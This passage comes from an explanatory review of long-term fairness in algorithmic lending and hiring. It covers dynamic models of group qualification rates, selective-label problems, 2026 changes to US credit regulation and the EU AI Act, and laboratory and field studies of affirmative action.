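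They developed one algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. With high probability, its total shortfall compared with the best policy and its total excess unfairness each grow no faster than about the square root of the number of training episodes. The bound on each average per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. They also adapted an existing deep-learning method that has no such guarantee. Their version gives fairness almost no weight at the start of an episode and full weight at the end, so it can allow a gap early in order to close it later.

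In the experiments, people again copied successful members of their own group. One set of experiments used features fitted to the "Adult" dataset, drawn from US census records, with 16 starting points and episodes of 150 rounds. The algorithms had to accept as many qualified people as possible while respecting demographic parity. An algorithm that gave equal weight to accuracy and demographic parity in the current round drove the qualification rates apart and increasingly violated demographic parity. Both learning algorithms raised the rates in both groups. In a second, purely synthetic population, the researchers made equal qualification rates the target, and both learning algorithms achieved it.

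The two groups' qualification rates rose together partly because the researchers measured success as the share of the whole population that was both qualified and accepted. The algorithm could therefore improve its score by making more people qualified. A lender with a different measure might have found it cheaper to equalise the rates by lowering the higher one.

The guarantee also requires a simplified description of how the population responds, and training takes many episodes. If a lender changed its policy once a year, a single episode of 150 rounds would last 150 years. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating the method would mean testing it on people, which they consider practically and ethically fraught.

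Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, estimate in advance how people move between credit-score bands, rather than learning by trial and error. They then search for a single fixed policy that leads to a chosen fair state. The policy is guaranteed to reach that state from any starting point if people can move from any band to any other, directly or in steps, and the movement does not repeat in a fixed cycle.

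They tested this on FICO scores for Black and White borrowers, sorted into four bands, and assumed rules for how scores change. One policy maximised profit while keeping the difference in true positive rates below one percentage point. Under this policy, the population settled into the same state from all ten random starting distributions over the 200 simulated rounds. In a separate comparison, a similar policy earned slightly less than lenders that retrained every round to maximise profit. Lenders that retrained every round under equal opportunity ended up approving everybody.

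Early fairness was a poor predictor of later fairness. A second policy maximised repayment rates while avoiding an overall loss. When only repaid loans changed people's scores, its true positive rates were more equal than the first policy's for about 40 rounds, then became highly unequal. Neither policy aimed to equalise repayment rates, but Rateike and colleagues show how to add that as a condition. If no suitable policy exists, they recommend choosing a different goal. Another option, suggested by Zhang and colleagues' third proposition, is to change people's chances directly.

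### After the programme ends

In Raab and Liu's model, the bank can return to a shared threshold as soon as the rates are equal, because a shared threshold never changes the ratio between the communities' odds. If the bank stopped using separate thresholds after two rounds, before the rates were equal, the gap would stay at about six points instead of returning to 41.

But equality under a shared threshold is only neutrally stable, so if a shock then lowered Barton's rate by two points, the gap would stay at about two points. The gap would shrink by more than 60% in the next round with separate thresholds, and nearly double with demographic parity. A regulator who wants equality to last would need to keep watching the rates, and might have to intervene again.

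A temporary programme has no lasting effect if the loop leads to the same state from every starting point. In the earlier example, Ashby and Barton settle at 60% and 40% because Ashby has better schools. If a programme raises Barton's rate to 60% and then stops without having improved its schools, the rate falls to 48% in the next round, 43% in the one after, and eventually 40%. The method that Rateike and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It leads to a fair state from any starting point, but if a bank then switches to another policy whose end state doesn't depend on the starting point either, the population will move to the state that policy produces, however equal the groups have become.

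A short programme is most useful when a group's qualification rate can settle at either a low or a high level. Coate and Loury's temporary bonus for workers is one such programme, and Hu and Chen's hiring rule has a similar effect through reputation.

Luck can also reopen a gap, as in the college model from *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*. Suppose the college has places for 30% of people, and 90% of attendees are qualified in the next generation. Both groups' qualification rates then settle at 27% on average, and any gap that opens halves about every five generations. If only half of attendees were qualified in the next generation, most of the gap would close in one generation.

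The size of these chance gaps depends mainly on the size of the groups. The researchers simulated 100 generations with places for 10% of people. With about 10 people in each group, nearly all the qualified people belonged to the same group at some point in a typical run. With about 100 in each, the largest gap was still around 10 percentage points. Luck therefore matters much less in a whole country's university admissions than in a small firm's promotions.

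A small advantage for the leading group can produce a large permanent gap. Suppose people in that group who miss out on college are three percentage points more likely to be qualified in the next generation than their counterparts in the other group. With the college from the first example, the rates settle at about 35% for the leading group and 20% for the other. If the advantage is 15 points or more, the other group's rate falls to zero. More places would narrow the gap but not close it. With places for 40% of people instead of 30%, the three-point advantage would still produce a lasting gap of about 11 points.

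## Can an institution measure the rates and lawfully act on them?

In most of the models so far, the bank has two advantages that real lenders lack. It knows how scores relate to repayment among all applicants, including those it refuses, and it is free to treat Ashby and Barton differently if that would close the gap.

### Repayment is visible only for borrowers

Suppose the qualification rates are 60% in Ashby and 20% in Barton, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0. Its repayment records then cover 57% of Ashby and 30% of Barton. Of these borrowers, 89% repay in Ashby and 57% in Barton. A bank that mistook these repayment rates for qualification rates would overestimate both and calculate a gap of 32 points instead of 40.

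The records can also hide the gap. If the bank raised its threshold in Barton to 1.23, it would lend to only 9% of people there, and 89% of those borrowers would repay, the same share as in Ashby. The rates would look equal, although nobody in either town had changed and the bank was now refusing 59% of Barton's qualified people.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision selects whose outcome (or "label") becomes known. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that having no gap among accepted people does not guarantee that there is no gap in the population. An algorithm trained to shrink the recorded gap may do so just by choosing different borrowers. The records are even less useful for checking equal opportunity, because everyone in them got a loan, so the true positive rate calculated from them is always 100% in both groups.

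The same-features assumption would make the problem much easier. In the example, the odds of repaying at any given score are six times as high in Ashby as in Barton. The same ratio holds among borrowers, because the bank selects on the score alone, so the bank could learn it by comparing borrowers with the same score. If the bank also knew where the two curves were centred, it could work out each community's rate from the average score of all its applicants. But commercial credit scores probably violate the assumption, in which case the bank can learn little from borrowers' records about the people below the threshold.

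### Filling in the missing outcomes

A bank can also predict whether the people it refused would have repaid, and combine the predictions with its records. Write R for the share of a community that the bank refuses, and E for the amount by which the predictions overstate the qualification rate among those people. Then

estimated gap = true gap + R_A × E_A − R_B × E_B

At a threshold of 0, the bank refuses 70% of people in Barton, and 4.5% of those refused are qualified. If the bank's model estimates that 14.5% of them are qualified and makes no error in Ashby, Barton's estimated qualification rate is 27% and the gap between Barton and Ashby appears to be 33 points.

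*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the estimated gap and the combined prediction error are each at most half that limit. The bank can't observe the error among people it refused, but it can estimate that error from similar borrowers. This requires that everyone who might be refused had some chance of acceptance in an earlier round. A bank that has always used a threshold of 0 has never lent to anyone below it, so it would have to lend at random to some people it expects to default.

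The paper's algorithm, SELLF, learns a lending policy and a prediction model together. It applies one penalty when the estimated gap exceeds half the limit, and another when the people it accepts become too different from those it refuses. The researchers tested it in three simulations that combined real data with invented dynamics, and set the limit at 0.05.

| Setting | Gap measured | Maximising reward only | SELLF | Fairness method that sees every outcome |
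|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, US credit scores | True positive rates | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bail, COMPAS data | Accuracy of decisions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Exam preparation, Brazilian school data | Qualification rates | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

(The paper's text gives SELLF's gap in lending as 0.05, not 0.03.) Three existing methods that measured fairness only among accepted people had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in lending, little better than the lender that ignored fairness. But fairness reduced profit. Each lender started with 1,000 units, and the one that ignored fairness finished with about 1,625, while SELLF finished with about 1,246.

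Equal qualification rates are the goal only in the third setting. The algorithm chooses students for a preparatory course and receives exam results only for those students. SELLF raised the disadvantaged group's pass rate more than any other method, but it missed the limit by a wide margin. The method that had every result also missed it by a wide margin, which suggests that missing data was not the main obstacle. The researchers note that students' starting positions and the assumed dynamics strongly influenced who passed, which left the decisions less influence.

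### Higher scores without higher qualification

Even complete repayment records would not stop people from gaming the score. Suppose every unqualified person in Barton gains one point, perhaps by paying to be added to a stranger's long-standing credit card account. Their scores centre on 0 instead of −1, so half of them get loans at a threshold of 0. The bank accepts 57% of Barton, the same as in Ashby, and the average score is 0.2 in both places. An auditor who inferred qualification rates from scores would conclude that Barton's rate equalled Ashby's, although it is still 20%.

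The error would become clear when only 30% of Barton's borrowers repaid. But correcting it would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A bank serving two equally large communities, with the usual payoffs, would raise its shared threshold to about 0.45 and then refuse 29% of qualified people in each community instead of 16%.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* cites Xie and Zhang's work on how repeated retraining on data from people who adapt to the rule can produce lasting disparities, even when each round meets a fairness constraint. Gaming differs from the mismeasured outcomes discussed earlier because the repayment records are accurate and only the features are misleading.

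### People who stop applying

A bank normally has data on its applicants, not on the whole community. If Barton has 200 qualified and 800 unqualified residents, its qualification rate is 20%. That rate stays the same when residents stop applying to the bank, but the rate among applicants can change. It rises from 20% to 33% if half of the unqualified residents stop applying, and falls to 11% if half of the qualified ones leave for a competitor instead.

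*Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) models how a company's decisions affect who takes part, because each group's participation depends on how well the company serves it. In one illustration, 17% of a group participates when service quality is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, 50% at 0.62 and 83% at 0.70.

A company that retrains in the ordinary way treats its current users as fixed, so it gives more weight to the group that participates more. Retraining then improves service for that group, often by making it worse for the other, and more of the other group leaves. In simulations by Raab and colleagues, based on US census data and film ratings, ordinary retraining rarely reached a good solution that kept participation rates close together. In one simulation, it left the widest gap of the methods compared. They chose the starting points and response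 curves to show a variety of outcomes, so these results don't indicate how common the problem is in reality.

Their own method did reach such solutions, but the company has to know how a small change in its policy would affect participation. They suggest estimating this from randomised trials. The model also assumes that the mix of people within a group does not change as participation falls. If that were true of Barton, the rate among applicants would remain accurate and the harm would be the lost loans. The rate becomes misleading only if qualified and unqualified people leave at different rates.

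### Different cut-offs in hiring

Suppose the institution has measured the rates accurately. Raab and Liu's simulation closes the gap with a separate threshold for each group, and whether that is legal depends partly on what defines the groups. US discrimination law protects people from discrimination based on race or sex, but not on town of residence as such, so suppose from here on that most of Ashby is White and most of Barton is Black.

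The main federal statute for employers is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the EEOC publishes and enforces. Under it, employers may not adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991 to end "race norming", the practice of scoring candidates against others of their own race.

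The ban makes no exception for a good long-term purpose. It covers both the lower threshold that demographic parity might require for Barton and the higher one that closes the gap in Raab and Liu's simulation. Another subsection forbids race or sex from being a motivating factor in any employment practice, even alongside other factors. That subsection would apply even if an algorithm's rating of a CV is not a "test", as an employer might argue. Hu and Chen's rule for entry-level jobs, which requires firms to hire from each group in proportion to its size, would face the same problem.

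Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a practice treats everybody alike but harms one group more than another. A shared threshold has this effect whenever the qualification rates differ. The employer can defend the threshold by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, but can still lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. The statute therefore gives employers a reason to look for better tests without requiring equal qualification rates.

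### Credit after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. A threshold that depended on an applicant's race would ordinarily break that rule. The main exception was the special purpose credit programme, through which a lender could offer credit to a disadvantaged group.

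The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed this exception in April 2026 by amending Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for such a programme. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the ban as applying to for-profit creditors. Even the old exception would probably not have permitted a stricter threshold for Barton, since its purpose was to extend credit to disadvantaged people.

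The same rule removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims under Regulation B, and states that the Act does not recognise such claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, published by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, dates the test to 1977 and links the change to an April 2025 executive order. That order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. It did not repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, which only Congress can do.

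The credit rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, cites the CFPB's own view that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit, while others may benefit from lower prices or faster applications. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them.

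If the rule survives, federal credit regulation will leave a lender little reason to close the gap and few ways to do it directly. A lender that uses a shared threshold and ignores race complies, no matter how far apart the acceptance rates are or how long they stay apart. State law can differ, and New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rule since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging that rule in federal court, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. A lender with an accurate score does face this pressure, because the easiest way to equalise acceptance rates is to treat the groups differently.

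Regulation B also makes the rates harder to measure, because it limits when lenders may collect information such as race. Mortgage lenders must record race for monitoring, but many other lenders have to infer it. Inferring race from postcodes distorted VantageScore's audit of its own credit score. In May 2026, the CFPB stopped requiring small-business lenders to report reasons for refusals or use detailed categories of race and ethnicity.

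### Sensitive data in the EU

European data-protection law gives special protection to some kinds of personal information, including ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. A bank can therefore compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, use specially protected data to detect and correct bias.

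The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, replaced this provision on 27 July 2026. DLA Piper, a law firm, explains that the new Article 4a creates a specific legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems may do so only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the change as an extended legal basis and lists it among the changes that affect both providers and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

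Article 4a would help a bank find out whether its scores favour one ethnic group, but it is less clear that it would let the bank track a qualification gap for decades. In the bank example, the scores treat equally qualified people alike, so a regulator might not regard the gap as bias. PwC's *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* also lists, among the original proposal's safeguards, deleting the data once the bias had been corrected. A bank that deleted the data could not check whether a later shock had reopened the gap. Permission to use ethnic data to correct a system also does not allow the bank to give each ethnic group its own threshold, which is a matter for equality law.

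### What a shared threshold leaves open

An institution can still change the features it uses. A lender can collect more information from every applicant, which would reduce mistakes about qualified people whose scores are noisy. It can also lend to some applicants below the threshold, chosen at random regardless of group, to learn how many would repay. The investment policy described earlier, which accepts anyone whose score is likely to rise, also uses one rule for both groups.

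Lenders can also encourage people in Barton to apply. Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage applicants, and Venable notes that the 2026 rule no longer focuses on encouraging statements directed at particular groups. This should make it safer to advertise in Barton. But the change may also make it easier for lenders to avoid Black communities when they place branches or advertise, which the previous rule had stopped, according to Rouzer.

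None of this guarantees equal rates. If people copy only their neighbours, as in Raab and Liu's model, no shared threshold can change the odds ratio between the communities, but support that makes qualifying more rewarding in one of them can. For example, starting from the equilibrium at 63.4% and 22.4%, suppose borrowers in Barton who repay in full get a rebate that raises their "success" value from 1.0 to 1.2. Barton's odds would then grow about 18% faster than Ashby's each round, and the rates would become equal after about 11 rounds under a shared threshold. Ashby's rate would still fall, because the bank relaxes the threshold as Barton improves, and unqualified people in both places get more loans.

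In the United States, a rebate based on income or place would be easier to defend than one based on race, although a lender that chose Barton because of its racial make-up could still face a claim of intentional discrimination. The lender would also have to end the rebate once the qualification rates were equal, or Barton's rate would overtake Ashby's. The lender could not determine when the rates were equal from the repayment records of accepted applicants alone.

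## What do experiments and field data show?

Researchers have tested few of these models on people. Even the simulations that start from real data use invented responses, and the theoretical papers rely on argument. For example, Mouzannar and colleagues assume that people respond only to acceptance rates in their own group. They justify this by saying that influence across groups is arguably weaker, but they do not estimate either kind of influence.

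The tests discussed here come from economics, and most concern jobs. They provide evidence on whether an employer's belief about a group can come true because workers respond to it, whether preferential treatment helps people or makes them complacent, and whether gains outlast the policy that produced them. They provide much less evidence on whether people copy their peers.

### Workers who qualified more than the theory predicted

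Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, had people play workers in Coate and Loury's model while a computer played the employers. The experiment reproduced most features of the outcome in which requiring equal hiring ends a stereotype, but it did not reproduce the patronising equilibrium.

The subjects qualified too often for a patronising equilibrium to form. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), a working paper on the same experiment, attributed this to a "certainty effect", which usually means that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. In the simple version of the model with three test results, workers in a patronising equilibrium are certain to get the better job if they qualify and have only a chance of it if they don't. Someone who likes certainty will therefore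 pay more to qualify than the average gain would justify.

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, also studied what happens when the hiring rule ends. Their 90 subjects, students at Deakin University in Melbourne, all played workers from the disadvantaged group. The instructions described an "investment game" and did not mention discrimination. In each round, subjects learned their cost of qualifying, a random number from 0 to 100 points, and decided whether to pay it. The better job was worth 100 points more than the ordinary one. The subjects played ten rounds without a quota, then 15 with one and ten after its removal.

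The experiment had three versions, which differed in what the computerised employers believed about the two groups. Each version had 30 subjects. The table gives the predicted share of decisions to qualify, followed by the actual share.

| Predicted effect of the quota | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the stereotype | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| Raises qualification, but the stereotype remains | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
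| Lowers qualification | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

The subjects qualified more often than predicted in all nine cases. In the first version, the computer acted as if 10% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the advantaged group were qualified, but the disadvantaged subjects qualified 45% of the time before the quota began. An employer who learned from experience would have had no reason to keep treating them worse, but the computer held its hiring standard fixed until the quota. This is evidence against self-fulfilling beliefs, at least in this setting, because employers' low expectations did not lead the disadvantaged subjects to qualify as rarely as expected.

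The third version tests whether a quota can weaken the motivation to qualify, and the evidence is mixed. The share of subjects who qualified fell from 59% to 46% under the quota, but subjects in all versions tended to qualify less often as the session went on. The drop is significant in a regression that ignores this drift, but a regression that allows for it shows no effect. Feltovich and colleagues rely on the second regression. They also find that people qualified more once the quota ended, as the theory predicts for this version.

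Feltovich and colleagues suggest that subjects may simply have tried harder whenever something changed. After five of the six policy changes, qualification rose at first, but the increases tended to fade. Real decisions about education take years, so people may approach them differently.

### Employers who did not change their minds

A stereotype did take hold in an experiment with human employers. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, divided 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine, into workers and firms. Each worker kept the same colour, green or purple, throughout. In every round, a worker decided whether to invest in training while a firm, which could see only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Investing left a worker 200 tokens better off if the firm hired them and 400 worse off if it did not.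 Hiring benefited the firm only if the chance that the worker had invested was at least two-thirds.

In the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers so much that it never paid. About 90% of green workers invested in training, compared with 5–14% of purple workers. Training costs were equal for the rest of the session. After ten rounds with equal costs, firms received a subsidy for every purple worker they hired. The subsidy ended before the last ten rounds. The table shows results from the second stage onwards, with green workers first.

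| Subsidy per purple hire | Measure | Equal costs | With subsidy | After subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Invested | 86% / 50% | 76% / 65% | 80% / 48% |
| | Hired | 89% / 52% | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Invested | 89% / 58% | 78% / 69% | 83% / 59% |
| | Hired | 90% / 54% | 72% / 86% | 78% / 52% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Invested | 83% / 75% | 74% / 88% | 80% / 67% |
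| | Hired | 83% / 63% | 69% / 85% | 71% / 63% |

The stage with equal costs supports the idea of self-fulfilling beliefs. By then the two colours differed only in their history, but firms still hired fewer purple workers, and fewer purple workers invested. But the effect was far from complete. Only eight of the 67 purple workers never invested during this stage, and the investment gap had shrunk from about 80 points to between 8 and 36.

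While they lasted, the subsidies narrowed or reversed the gaps, but most of the difference returned afterwards. This happened even with the 900-token subsidy, which made it profitable to hire a purple worker whether or not the worker had invested. Dianat and colleagues asked participants in every round what they expected the other side to do, and firms' expectations about purple workers barely changed. Without a subsidy, firms with those expectations would have hired purple workers less than half the time during the two shorter programmes and 67% of the time during the longer one.

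Dianat and colleagues conclude that longer programmes have somewhat more lasting effects, but their evidence is weak. In the groups with the 20-round subsidy, the investment gap was only 8 points before the subsidy and 13 points afterwards. The hiring gap fell from 20 points to 8, but only because firms hired fewer green workers. They hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the subsidy.

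The display of past results may also have favoured the longer programme. Participants saw each colour's average investment rate over all previous rounds, including the first ten, when training was too expensive for purple workers. When the shorter 200-token subsidy ended, this average was roughly 41% for purple workers, although 65% had invested during the subsidy. After the longer subsidy, the average was about 64%, close to the two-thirds that firms needed. Participants' beliefs did not simply match these averages, but the averages may have influenced them. Similarly, if a bank trained its classifier on all its old records, instead of on the current population as in most of the models, the classifier would be slow to reflect changes in Barton.

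This experiment could not produce a patronising equilibrium because purple workers gained most from training when they were sure of being hired. In Coate and Loury's model, workers have no reason to qualify if they will get the job anyway. Whether a hiring preference encourages or discourages effort may therefore depend on whether the job itself rewards skill.

### Studying for a prize

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, found both responses among students in a field experiment. They paid students based on their performance relative to others on a mathematics exam, and tracked how much the students practised on a website. Affirmative action led most of the disadvantaged students it targeted to study more and score higher, but the scores of the most able students in the targeted group fell.

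This fits Coate and Loury's argument that the reward for effort is greatest when the standard is neither too high nor too low. An easier standard gives students who had little chance of a prize a realistic one, while those who would probably have won anyway can put in less effort. A model in which everyone in Barton responds the same way to a lower threshold would leave out this difference.

Cotton and colleagues measured effort before the prizes were awarded, but Zhang and colleagues' "leg-up" and "lack of motivation" effects concern what happens to people after an institution accepts them. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about their theorems.

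### The same cashier under different managers

What happens after hiring can matter too. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers in 34 branches of a French grocery chain. They classed the 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers. A computer program set the shifts, so new cashiers could not choose their managers and worked with different ones on different days.

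The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair North African names with words for bad employees. When their manager scored as more biased, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers did not show this pattern. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Across all days, the difference was 2%, which could be due to chance.

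Glover and colleagues found little sign that biased managers treated minority workers with hostility. The managers seem instead to have interacted less with them. In a later survey, minority workers were less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. Only half of the cashiers surveyed responded, so this explanation is less certain than the main result. Because the managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the shifts, poor performance by minority workers could have caused the bias. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

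Most of the models treat a person's qualification as fixed before the institution decides, but in these shops a cashier's performance depended partly on which manager was in charge that day. A shared hiring threshold would not remove a gap that managers create after hiring. An auditor who compared only average performance would miss that gap, because the averages were about the same for both groups. Glover and colleagues think this may be because the chain set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants, and biased managers then cancelled out the resulting advantage in performance.

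This is field evidence that an employer's beliefs can affect performance, but through a different mechanism from Coate and Loury's. The cashiers' effort changed from day to day, which doesn't show whether people invest less in skills before they apply.

### Gains that outlasted the duty

The subsidies in the laboratory had little lasting effect, but some real programmes have done better. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studies Executive Order 11246, which required firms with sizeable US government contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms gained and lost contracts at different times, so Miller could compare workplaces before, during and after the period when the requirement applied. The main sample covers 36,030 workplaces between 1978 and 2004.

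Before a workplace came under the duty, the Black share of its employees followed the same trend as elsewhere. Over the next five years, the share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from about 14%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. The gains lasted just as well at firms that never won another contract, which suggests that firms weren't keeping up their efforts only in the hope of winning one.

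An earlier study by Kurtulus found an increase of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within four years. Miller argues that such studies underestimate the effect because they compare current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors. If former contractors keep their gains, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks.

Miller suggests that employers had learned to screen applicants better, for example by developing job tests, training recruiters or building links with schools, and that these improvements stayed useful after the duty ended. The firms in Dianat and colleagues' experiment could not improve their screening in these ways. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and Miller cannot rule out that employers changed their beliefs, or that Black workers preferred workplaces with more Black colleagues.

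Whatever the reason, the result doesn't show that more people became qualified. The duty applied to individual firms, so it would have had little effect on the value of training in the wider labour market. If Miller is right about screening, the firms raised the true positive rate for Black applicants while the qualification rate barely changed. That is evidence of lasting gains in hiring, but not of converging qualification rates.

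Gains also lasted in US police forces and other law enforcement agencies. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Amalia Miller and Segal (2012) used discrimination lawsuits to study affirmative action that outsiders had imposed on these agencies. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains did not erode in the 15 years after the programmes ended. However, according to Conrad Miller, who studied the contractors, the Black share of employment at these agencies stopped growing.

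The effect on federal contractors seems to have disappeared in later years. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applies a method based on Miller's to US data from 2000 to 2014 and finds no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even randomly assigned audits made no difference, which suggests that enforcement was weak. Miller reports that the government reviewed about 1% of the workplaces under the duty in 2004. These results are consistent with the evidence on persistence, because a duty has to produce gains before they can last. But they mean we can't assume that every such duty will produce the earlier gains.

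### Men, women and degrees

Gaps between groups can close over longer periods. In Mouzannar and colleagues' example of American bachelor's degrees, 13% of men and 8% of women had one in 1967, compared with 32% of men and 33% of women in 2015. But this is weak evidence about how people respond to decisions. Even if a young woman's chance of getting a degree had jumped to 33% in 1967, the share among all women would have taken decades to catch up, because that share includes older women.

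The odds of having a degree were 1.7 times as high for men as for women in 1967, but slightly lower for men than for women in 2015. In Raab and Liu's model, a shared threshold would have kept the ratio at 1.7, so only about 21% of women would have had degrees by the time 32% of men did. The gap therefore did not follow the model. But the model assumes that each group learns only from its own members, and men and women grow up in the same families, so the figures cannot show whether people in more separate communities copy one another.

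We also can't tell what closed the gap from two national averages with no comparison group. Many things changed between 1967 and 2015, including college admissions, the jobs open to women, the age at which people married and what families expected of their daughters. Several of the models could produce the same convergence, whether through equal rewards for qualifying, contact between the groups or greater support for women. A degree also depends partly on a college's decision to admit someone, so the share of people with degrees is not a pure measure of qualification.

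### Tests that are still missing

None of these studies tests the central claim of Raab and Liu's model, that people copy successful members of their own group. Bakker and colleagues found that where people grow up affects their later repayment, which is compatible with the claim, but schools and local incomes could have the same effect. In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, workers saw how often others of their colour had invested but not how much those others had earned, so they could not tell whose choices were worth copying.

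Researchers could modify that experiment to test the effect of a shared threshold. They could hide workers' colours from the firms after the first ten rounds and show workers what others of their colour earned. If people respond mainly to rewards, the two groups' investment rates should quickly become equal, as in Coate and Loury's model. If they copy successful people of their own colour, the ratio between the groups' odds of investing should stay roughly constant, as in Raab and Liu's model.

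These studies also don't show whether a loan makes someone more or less likely to repay the next one, although much of the theory uses lending as its example. A bank could find out by approving a random selection of applicants just below its threshold and later comparing them with similar people it had refused. It could judge both sets by how they kept up with other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. It would have to do this separately in Ashby and Barton, because many of the theorems assume that people in both places respond to a decision the same way.
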